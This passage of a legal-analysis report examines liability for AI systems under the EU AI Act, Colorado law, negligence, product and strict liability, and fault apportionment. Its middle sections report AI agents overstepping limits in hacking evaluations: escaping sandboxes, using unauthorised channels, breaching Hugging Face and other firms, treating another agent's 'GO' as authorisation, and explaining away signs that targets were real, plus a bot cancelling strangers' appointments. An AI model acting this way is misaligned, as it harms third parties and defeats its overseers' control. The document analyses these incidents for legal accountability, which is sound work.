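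In a common use that falls between polishing and ranking, the recruiter asks for a table comparing the candidates' skills, degrees and experience, then chooses among them without asking for a ranking. CERRE finds it unclear whether this would make the company a provider under EU law. Under the EU Act, a system that only does preparatory work for a human assessment can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them automatically from their personal data. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds that, under the Commission's draft, a system that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation is doing more than preparation. A plain table of degrees might therefore stay out of the high-risk category, but one with a "suitability" column would not. Colorado's test leads to much the same line and is simpler to apply, because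 it depends directly on whether an inference by the system affected the outcome.

EU law clearly covers ranking job applicants, but who has the provider's duties depends on what the developer has written about the assistant. If the developer promotes it for hiring, or promises general office help without excluding hiring, the Commission's draft already treats ranking as part of the assistant's purpose. The recruiter hasn't changed that purpose, so the developer is the provider and the company is only a deployer. This may be common, since DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention human resources and recruitment in their marketing.

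Now suppose the developer has clearly excluded hiring in all its materials. By using the assistant for hiring, the company has given it a new, high-risk purpose and probably becomes its provider. The company would then have to assess and document a system it did not build. The exclusion may also release the developer from its duty to help, if it amounts to a clear statement that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A careful developer can therefore avoid the high-risk rules, pass the provider's duties to a customer that ignores the exclusion, and withhold its documentation.

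In Colorado the company stays a deployer. The law treats someone who turns a system into a decision-making tool as a developer, but not if they use it only internally. The company would have to tell applicants about the ranking, explain the rejection to the 58-year-old and offer her a human review. If she sued for age discrimination under state law, the system's developer would share the fault only if it had provided for this use.

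| What the recruiter does | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Polishes CVs | Company is an ordinary deployer | Outside the law |
| Compares candidates in a table | Unclear | Outside the law unless an inference affects the outcome |
| Ranks them, and the developer promotes hiring uses | Developer is the provider; company has Article 26 duties | Both have duties and can share the fault |
| Ranks them, and the developer has consistently excluded hiring | Company probably becomes the provider | Company has the deployer's duties; developer is not liable under the new law |

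In the last row, it is unclear whether Colorado's chatbot exemption applies. The exemption requires that "a person" has not intended the tool for such decisions. If that includes the recruiter, the exemption ends once the recruiter starts ranking applicants, and the company has to notify them. If it means only the developer, the assistant remains exempt, and the company avoids the notice and review duties by breaking the developer's rules. A court should prefer the first reading, since the legislature is very unlikely to have meant to reward a company for breaking those rules. Under either reading, the 58-year-old could still sue the company under existing discrimination law.

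The rules in the EU column will not apply until 2 December 2027. Even then, a high-risk system lawfully in use before that date generally stays outside them until someone significantly changes its design. A company that sets up its ranking tool in 2026 might therefore avoid these duties for years. In the meantime, the rejected applicant would have to rely on anti-discrimination and data-protection law.

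### Duties without the information to meet them

Companies that become providers this way can reasonably complain that the AI Act expects them to know how the developer trained the model, whether its training data were biased and how the system performs for different groups of people. A company that rents access to a chatbot knows almost none of this.

The rules on sharing information have gaps. The original developer can protect its trade secrets. A company that changes a system's purpose has no clear duty to tell the developer, and a developer with thousands of customers can't monitor them all. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles the Act defines. Article 25(4) requires suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and help it needs, and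 the 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of what such suppliers provide. This paragraph has no exception for developers that have forbidden high-risk uses, so according to CERRE's companion paper, it is unclear whether a developer released from helping under another paragraph still has to help under this one.

A supporter of the rule can reply that the company chose to rank candidates with a general assistant. It could have bought a tool whose maker had assessed it for recruitment, or left the ranking to people. If it can't obtain the documentation, it should stop using the assistant this way, because a company shouldn't reject people with a ranking tool when it can't find out whether the tool is biased.

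The company could also find out more than the complaint suggests by running each of 100 CVs through the assistant twice, changing only the year of graduation. If 30 reach the top fifth with a recent year but only 18 do with an earlier one, the assistant is ranking people lower because they appear older. The company can do this without access to the model, and it knows better than the developer which jobs it is filling. But the test does not show what was in the training data, which a provider also has to examine.

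The reply works well for a company that deliberately builds a ranking tool. It is much weaker for a small firm whose recruiter asks a chatbot to compare six CVs, because that firm may not know it has taken on a manufacturer's duties. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. The duties under Article 26 would better suit such occasional use, with someone competent checking the result, keeping a record and telling the applicants. The provider's full duties make more sense once a company makes the ranking part of its regular hiring procedure.

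## When an AI agent does what nobody asked

In variant E, a patient asks the clinic's bot for the earliest possible slot, and the bot cancels other patients' appointments to free one. Nobody chose this harmful act, whereas a company that ranks job applicants with a chatbot has at least chosen to rank them.

The patient broke no rule, the clinic had let the bot change the calendar, and no outsider had hijacked the bot. It did its task by finding an earlier slot, but this left people who had no part in the conversation worse off.

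Something similar may already have happened. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a man in Australia wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full and told his AI agent to get him one. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took the place away from another customer. The clinic's bot didn't need to break in, because it already had access. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much more serious cases, in which their agents had entered other organisations' systems.

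### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software inside a sealed environment and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on those tasks got onto the internet, exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

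They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI later disclosed that an agent had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services (eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026)).

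Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and in some of their written reasoning they described the attack as outside the task. One agent held back until another posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Others declined to take part. An employee who breaks the rules on a colleague's word can at least be asked whether the colleague had any authority, but here both parties were AI agents.

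OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". It had run the tests without the safeguards in its customers' versions. It found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its existing monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had seen signs of unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't know how much those signs mattered.

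These admissions would help Hugging Face if it sued for negligence, because they describe precautions OpenAI already had and warnings it had already received. The federal rule on later safety measures would probably exclude evidence of the controls OpenAI added afterwards, but not of the ones it already had and didn't use.

### Anthropic's two accounts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. In each case, Anthropic had given a model a hacking exercise built by an outside partner and told the model it had no internet access. But the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

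| Model | What it did | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | The company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour | The systems' owners, chiefly a security company whose database the model then entered |
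| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one application, then stopped after concluding that it was real | The application's owner |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | The owners of those systems |

In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", while noting that its partner could also have caught the problem. In September it withdrew the claim about operational failure. It now attributes the attacks partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

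Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%.

The correction changes who looks responsible. If a bad set-up caused the problem, the blame falls on whoever connected the machines, since a human tester given the same false information might have made the same mistake. If the model was reckless, Anthropic's product has a flaw. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything and further safeguards apply.

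Anthropic made the correction because it now thinks it was wrong to treat the models' written reasoning as proof of what they believed. If the clinic's log shows the bot reasoning that the other patients had probably forgotten their appointments, that line is weak evidence for either side in court.

In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). The Institute chose the conditions and Anthropic built the model, so each could argue that the other was responsible.

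In all these exercises, a model with its usual safeguards removed was told to hack. They show what an agent may do to finish a task, but not how often a booking bot would cancel a stranger's appointment.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody is responsible. He called this the responsibility gap. His argument has three premises:

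1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict or control what it will do.
3. The machine cannot be responsible itself.

So nobody is responsible for some of what the machine does, and society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies this to agents. In variant E, the patient could not have predicted the cancellations, the clinic could not see how the bot would plan, and the developer had never seen the clinic's calendar. All three excuses are plausible, which leaves the other patients with nobody to blame.

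The first premise is too strong, though. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but we still blame him for deciding to drink and drive. Similarly, a company may be to blame for releasing an agent it knew to be unpredictable, even if it could not have predicted the particular act. Matthias's defenders can reply that this holds only if the company knew, or should have known, what sort of harm to expect, but that reply is weaker now than it was in 2004.

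*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) challenges the second premise. Hilbert argues that people make deliberate choices at every stage of an AI system's life. They choose what it optimises, what data it learns from, where a business uses it and what to ask it, and someone has to watch for harm afterwards. In his view, a court should trace those choices and grade each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the result was.

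For the clinic, that would mean asking whether the developer had rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means, why the clinic let the bot cancel appointments without approval, and who was checking the calendar. OpenAI's account suggests that such tracing is possible. The company found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to its model, and that training had reinforced them.

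However, the human choice behind an agent's behaviour is not necessarily wrong. Rewarding a model for finishing its work, for example, is sensible in itself. Hilbert accepts that people are less culpable for behaviour that was unforeseeable, so his approach narrows the responsibility gap without quite closing it.

Other critics think responsibility is more flexible than Matthias allowed. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), describes moral responsibility as a changing practice that can adapt to new kinds of technology. That may be true of morality, but it doesn't ensure that an injured patient can find a defendant able to pay compensation.

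Civil law has long made people pay for harm that was not their fault, and it does so often. Employers pay for their employees' carelessness, and manufacturers pay for defects that no reasonable inspection would have found. Someone injured by an AI agent can therefore still be compensated even if nobody is to blame. Holding someone criminally responsible is harder, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind.

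### Three proposals for closing it

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, think the responsibility gap also exists in civil law. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they have no legal personality. The agents' autonomy also protects the user, who made a lawful and very general request, and the developer, which can argue that its product has many lawful uses.

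They propose that a court examine how the agent pursued its goal, what it could predict and what safety features it had, and use these as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care. The court would then trace the agent's behavior, abilities and safety features back to the people whose choices produced them. If the clinic's bot had data showing that the cancelled patients were waiting for urgent tests, but nothing in its design made it take that into account, the court would treat this as evidence against whoever designed it.

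In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook calls for new offences. Users would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and those who knowingly get round an agent's guardrails would face offences that require intent. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks.

Hilbert thinks courts can handle most cases under existing law. He sees four remaining problems: dividing liability among many contributors, proving fault inside an opaque model, dealing with harms that appear only after release, and finding remedies that keep pace with the technology.

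Krook's rule for users is the hardest of the three to justify. A risk can be common knowledge among lawyers and engineers long before a patient who wants an early appointment has heard of it. The rule makes more sense for someone who runs an agent with broad access and has read about the break-ins. Hilbert disagrees with Mukherjee and Chang about whether the law is broken, but a court following either view would look at much the same design records.

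### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried more that the wrong person would be blamed than that nobody would. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The operator then protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by crushing.

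The death caused by Uber's test car in 2018 fits her description well. The local prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, although its engineers had disabled the emergency braking. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking down instead of at the road. But Uber had relied on one person to watch a machine that usually worked, which is a job people do badly.

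The clinic's receptionist could end up in a similar position. Suppose the clinic's procedures make her "responsible for the calendar" while the bot makes 300 changes a day. If she spends 20 seconds on each, checking them takes an hour and 40 minutes a day on top of her other work. A clinic that blames her for missing the cancellations is using her as a crumple zone. Her responsibility should depend on whether the clinic gave her the time, information and authority to stop them.

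### Carelessness and computer crime

Lawyers quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most claims over agents to be for negligence. They also expect foreseeability to become easier to prove if such incidents become more common. The first victims therefore have the weakest claims, and companies that deploy agents in 2027 will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

The patient in variant E was hardly careless, since people who ask a receptionist for an early appointment don't add that other patients should keep theirs. The Australian user may have been slightly more at fault because he knew the class was full, but a place could have opened up through an ordinary cancellation. The clinic is a more realistic defendant because it could have required a person to approve any change to someone else's booking. Even so, patients who lost only time face the courts' usual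 reluctance to compensate purely financial loss.

Companies whose systems an agent enters may also have a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil lawsuits as well as prosecutions. The US law firm Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a person who knowingly exploited a vulnerability to get into another company's systems would commit a crime. It adds that an agent may simply pursue its goal by methods that exceed its authorised scope.

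The statute requires intent, which makes it difficult to apply here. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company could be liable when an autonomous agent acts. A company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it, and nobody at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. The answer might differ if staff had watched an agent break in and let it carry on. The statute is little help in variant E anyway, because the clinic had authorised the bot to use the calendar.

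British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the UK's computer-misuse statute dates from 1990, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm online should be an offence. A court would then judge what the agent's owner did, which is much easier than judging what the agent "meant".

### Treating the agent like an employee

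If employers' liability for their employees' wrongs also covered AI agents, foreseeability would no longer be a problem, because the injured person would not have to show that the clinic expected the cancellations.

The rule needs two adjustments. An employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and software can't commit one in law. A court could instead ask whether a human doing the same thing would have been careless. A receptionist who cancelled strangers' appointments to please one caller would plainly be careless.

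The act must also fall within the scope of the job. An employer usually isn't liable when a delivery driver abandons the route to rob a shop, but it is liable when he speeds to finish the route. The clinic's bot is like the speeding driver. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued any goal beyond the assigned task. That is reassuring about the models, but it would count against Anthropic under this rule. OpenAI would have more room to dispute liability, since some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began helping the group.

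It is also unclear who the employer is. The clinic chose the bot and gave it access, so it fits the role in variant E. In the Australian case the nearest equivalent is the user, who could face a large bill because of software he rents by the month and cannot inspect. Hilbert points out that the rule links the deployer to the agent but may not cover the company whose training shaped the agent's tendencies.

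Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman precedent that could soften this. A master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered a slave to make. If the slave had traded with a fund that the master let him manage, the master was liable only up to the value of the fund. A modern version might limit a consumer's liability to the budget they gave the agent, say $500, and leave the rest to the developer. This limit would work better for bad purchases than for break-ins, where the damage is unrelated to the budget.

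### Product liability and strict liability

In a product liability claim, an injured patient would argue that the developer could have used a safer design, such as one that made the bot ask a person before cancelling anything. The developer would reply that the clinic set the permissions. In the EU, the recital on unexpected behaviour favours the patient, but the directive does not provide compensation for a lost appointment unless the delay causes an injury.

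Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons. OpenAI had also never put the main model on the market. Jahangir reports that the European debate about liability now includes harm during testing, before any commercial release.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, has written a model law for US states that would define the most advanced AI models as products. Courts would consider the developer's control mechanisms and pre-release testing when deciding whether an AI model was defective. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the AI model.

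A second model law from the Future of Life Institute (2026) goes further and would make these developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms, though not for smaller ones such as a cancelled appointment. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control.

Axios describes the choice between strict liability and negligence, which makes developers liable only if they fail to take reasonable precautions, as a core dispute. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, and its agent still causes outsiders an average of $5 of harm per task. Each task is worth $3 more to the customer than it costs to run. Under negligence the developer owes nothing, so the tasks go ahead and society loses $2 on each. Under strict liability the developer has to add the $5 to its price, so customers stop using the agent for these tasks but continue using it for tasks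 worth $8 more than they cost to run.

That is a good argument for strict liability when the harm falls on strangers, who can't protect themselves and don't benefit from the agent. It is weaker when the deployer could easily have prevented the harm, because a clinic that never pays has little reason to limit its bot's permissions. One large judgment might also bankrupt a small developer, so the rule depends on insurers being willing to cover such judgments. They may not be willing to cover catastrophes, and no developer could pay for the worst of those.

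### California's rule and the federal drafts

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would therefore fail outright in California. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, links the law to the Hugging Face incident and warns that organisations whose agents can reach outside systems may have a legal problem they don't know about. OpenAI both developed and used the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the law would cover it in either role.

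AB 316 is narrower than it sounds. It doesn't create a new claim, and a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The clinic could not defend itself in a California court by saying that the bot acted on its own, but it could make the nearly identical argument that no reasonable clinic would have expected the bot to cancel appointments. Defendants can't use Matthias's conclusion as a defence, but they can still rely on his second premise if they can prove it.

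The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call its liability regime ambitious. Representative Lori Trahan had already proposed a "CLAIM Act" in October to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), but neither proposal is law.

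Variant E fits the SAFE rule almost exactly, because the other patients are third parties and nobody intended the cancellations. If the rule covered the model behind the clinic's bot, those patients could seek compensation from the developer without first working out whether the clinic or the person who asked for the early slot had been careless. Hugging Face would have the same option against OpenAI.

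A developer could fairly object that it would be paying for the clinic's decision to let the bot cancel appointments without approval. It could manage that risk in its contracts by charging more for agents with wide permissions or by requiring the clinic to reimburse it, though a small clinic may be unable to pay. The rule's scope would also depend on whose intention counts. If an action is "unintended" whenever the developer did not want it, the rule might extend to attacks carried out by a model that a criminal has manipulated, and the developer would be liable for misuse as well as accidents. If the user's intention counts too, the rule covers only cases like the clinic's.

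Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

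## Dividing fault among several parties

In variant B, the clinic's bot gives a wrong dose to a patient who asked in good faith. A court may find that everyone involved was careless. Perhaps the developer never tested how its model answers dose questions, the clinic let the bot answer them anyway, and the patient ignored a leaflet that gave the right dose. The court then has to decide how much of the loss each bears.

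### The clinic case in figures

Suppose the patient's loss is $100,000 and a jury puts 50% of the fault on the clinic, 30% on the developer and 20% on the patient.

Under comparative fault, the patient's share of the fault is deducted from the award, which leaves $80,000. Under contributory negligence, a patient with any share of the fault gets nothing. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C., still apply that rule to most negligence claims. Maryland does not apply it to strict product liability, so a patient there who was partly at fault could still recover damages if a court treated the chatbot as a product. Most states reduce the award by the patient's share but deny it entirely once that share reaches a cut-off. Where the cut-off is 50%, a patient with 49% of the fault collects $51,000 and one with 50% collects nothing.

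A separate rule determines how much of the remaining $80,000 the patient can collect from each defendant. Under several liability, each pays only its own share, so the clinic owes $50,000 and the developer $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $80,000 from either defendant, and whichever pays can recover the other's share from it. The patient receives the same total under both rules as long as both defendants can pay.

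| Rule | Patient receives if both can pay | Patient receives if the clinic is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Comparative fault, several liability | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative fault, unpaid share divided among the others | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $80,000 | $80,000 |

If the clinic goes bankrupt, the patient bears its $50,000 share under several liability, and the developer bears it under joint and several liability. Some states instead divide that share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Here the developer, at 30%, would pay another $30,000, and the patient, at 20%, would bear the other $20,000. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a California appeals court doing this in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), where shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%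 after the court excluded the insolvent party.

Other states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half the fault. If the clinic is bankrupt and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, the patient collects $50,000. If the jury instead assigns 51% to the developer and 29% to the clinic, the patient collects $80,000.

Defenders of joint and several liability argue that when one wrongdoer is bankrupt, another wrongdoer should bear the loss rather than the person they injured. The usual objection is that a company with 1% of the fault could end up paying almost all of the damages. Both arguments are fair, and the objection is strongest when the injured person was far more careless than the company that pays.

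The user and the injured person may also be different people. If the patient's daughter asked the bot and passed on its answer, she could be sued. Suppose she and her father each bear 10% of the fault. He could recover up to $90,000, but under several liability $10,000 of that would have to come from her, and few fathers would sue a daughter for it.

### The same case in the EU

Under the EU's product liability directive, companies that are liable for the same damage "can be held liable jointly and severally". If a software firm had built the bot on the developer's model, the patient could claim the full sum from either company.

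The clinic usually falls outside the directive because it only uses the bot, though it could count as a maker if it presented the bot as its own product. Otherwise the patient has to sue the clinic under national law. Neither the clinic's carelessness nor an attacker's part in the harm reduces what the developer owes the patient. With the same shares and a loss of €100,000, the developer of a defective bot would owe €80,000, whereas several liability would limit it to €30,000. The developer can try to recover the clinic's share from the clinic, but bears the risk that the clinic is bankrupt.

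The directive lets courts reduce or refuse a patient's compensation when the patient's own fault helped cause the damage. It sets no percentages or cut-off, so courts in two countries could decide the same patient's case differently.

The directive also protects small software suppliers. A company that builds a small firm's software into its own product can agree by contract not to recover the money from that firm. The patient can still sue the small firm directly.

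### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided fault for a crash between Tesla and a careless driver, George McGee. On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving a Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's limit of 45 miles an hour, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

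Tesla blamed "a distracted driver" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), and it had good evidence. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that McGee told the emergency operator he hadn't been looking. He also accepted that it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign, and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

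The victims' side argued that Tesla should have expected drivers to behave like this. The manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on elsewhere. In the three months McGee owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict him. In 2017, federal crash investigators had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

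Judge Beth Bloom refused to treat McGee as the only cause. She held that an injury can have several legal causes, as long as each contributed substantially. She let the design claim go to trial because there was expert evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent.

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, it valued the losses suffered by Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and by Angulo at $70 million. Tesla's share was about $19.5 million and $23.1 million, or $42.6 million in total. Florida generally applies several liability to negligence and product claims, so the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's $86.4 million from Tesla. McGee had already settled with them. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, so Tesla owed $242.6 million in all. Tesla had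 turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to the car news site Electrek.

Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong, which probably helped the plaintiffs. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla blameless. But two trials with different facts can't show how much this difference mattered.

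In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which an insurers' association joined, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that makers are not insurers against every misuse. It warns of an "innovation tax" on companies that add new safety features. It also objects to the three safeguards the plaintiffs said were missing: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera that watches the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

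The Chamber's argument is strongest on braking, because a car that stops for objects beside the road may also stop for nothing and cause a crash behind it. It is weaker on limiting where Autopilot works, since the plaintiffs presented evidence that General Motors already did this with its own system. It is weakest on shutting out inattentive drivers. Tesla already did this, but drivers could get back in by parking for a moment, and Tesla could have prevented that. The plaintiffs still have difficulty showing causation on this point, because their own expert accepted that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot.

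The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending, and its latest update on the case dates from 9 July 2026.

### What jurors do with the AI's share

A verdict form lists people and companies, so a real verdict cannot show how much blame a jury would have put on the software. In November 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reported an experiment in which 199 people in the US acted as jurors online. Each judged two of four invented cases: a scam that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. In the data case, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted files belonging to a neighbour who shared the server.

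The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants divided fault among the victim, the company behind the AI system, the user and the AI system itself. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In the third, participants learned a legal rule for dividing losses and repeated the task while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

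Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then looked at where the AI system's share of the fault went in the second phase. Three participants started with the same split in the manuscript case: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system.

| Participant | Victim | Company | User |
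|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Kept the others in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

With a loss of $100,000, the victim could recover $90,000 on the first participant's figures but only $75,000 on the third's.

The researchers call it "leakage" when the AI system's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user, and they measured it in two ways. The absolute measure assumes the company should take over the AI system's entire share. By that measure, blame leaked in 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system. The proportional measure counts leakage only when the victim or the user ends up with more blame than they would if the remaining parties' shares were simply scaled up in proportion. By that measure, the figure was 27%.

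The absolute measure has some support in law. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, which took the employer past the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If courts treated the clinic's bot like an employee, they could add its share to the clinic's. But in two of the four invented cases the company had done nothing to cause the harm, and a juror could reasonably refuse to give it the AI system's share. The 27% is therefore better evidence that people shift blame onto victims and users. The sample is small, though, since only 13 answers put extra blame on the victim by that measure.

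Leakage would be worse for the patient in variant B than in the experiment, because the patient is both the user and the victim. Blame shifted to either role reduces that patient's compensation.

Learning the legal rules changed little. In the third phase, 10 of 258 answers moved across a threshold that decides who gets paid, as did 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, which preserved the victim's compensation, but otherwise repeated the earlier explanation. The researchers conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to help a victim.

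That goes somewhat further than the data. Under the 51% threshold rule, the likely effect ranged from slightly against victims to about 15 percentage points in their favour. An older study of real verdicts, which the researchers cite, found that juries in states with a 51% threshold were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim. Joint and several liability would also not help a victim who has been assigned the AI system's share of the blame.

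The participants all had university degrees. They worked alone from one-paragraph stories, without lawyers, witnesses or jury deliberation. The experiment also treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so it did not test how jurors would divide fault between the developer and the clinic.

### Four principles that point to different parties

The rules convert percentages of fault into payments, but they give juries little guidance on choosing the percentages. Lawyers and scholars have proposed assigning responsibility according to who had control or knowledge, who profited, or who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost.

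How much control each party had depends on the period considered. The parties did not dispute that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the Florida crash in the last five seconds before it. But in the three months before the crash, Tesla could have kept him out of Autopilot after any of the 23 shut-outs. In variant B, the patient had the final decision, but the clinic had decided what the bot could answer and the developer had decided how to train it.

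Knowledge often pulls the other way, because the patient decides last but knows least about how the bot fails.

Under the profit principle, whoever earns money from a risky activity should bear its costs. If the bot saves the clinic $30,000 a year in wages and the clinic pays the developer $2,400, most of the loss would fall on the clinic, which can't inspect or retrain the model. A developer that gives its model away would owe almost nothing, even though it controlled the training.

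Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) develops the idea of placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. Suppose each clinic has a 1% chance a year of causing a $100,000 injury, an expected loss of $1,000. A clinic can prevent the injury by spending $500 a year on blocking dose questions, or the developer can prevent it at every clinic for $600,000 a year. If the developer has 2,000 clinics, its fix costs $300 per clinic, so the developer should bear the loss. If it has only 500, its fix costs $1,200 per clinic, which is more than the expected loss, so each clinic should block the questions itself.

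Patients predictably skip leaflets, and a precaution that many people will not take is not really an easy one. A crude version of the principle would ignore this and leave the whole loss on the patient, on the grounds that reading the leaflet takes no effort. The principle is also harder to apply when two parties must both take care to prevent the harm, because it puts the loss on only one of them.

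The best starting point for dividing fault between companies seems to be which of them could have prevented the harm most cheaply, because both sides can bring evidence on what each could have done and what it would have cost. Knowledge should count for more when judging individuals, because someone who doesn't know a precaution is needed can't fairly be blamed for skipping it. Profit is most useful as a basis for assigning harm that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost, since the company that gains from the activity can add the loss to its prices.

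### Insurance and punitive damages

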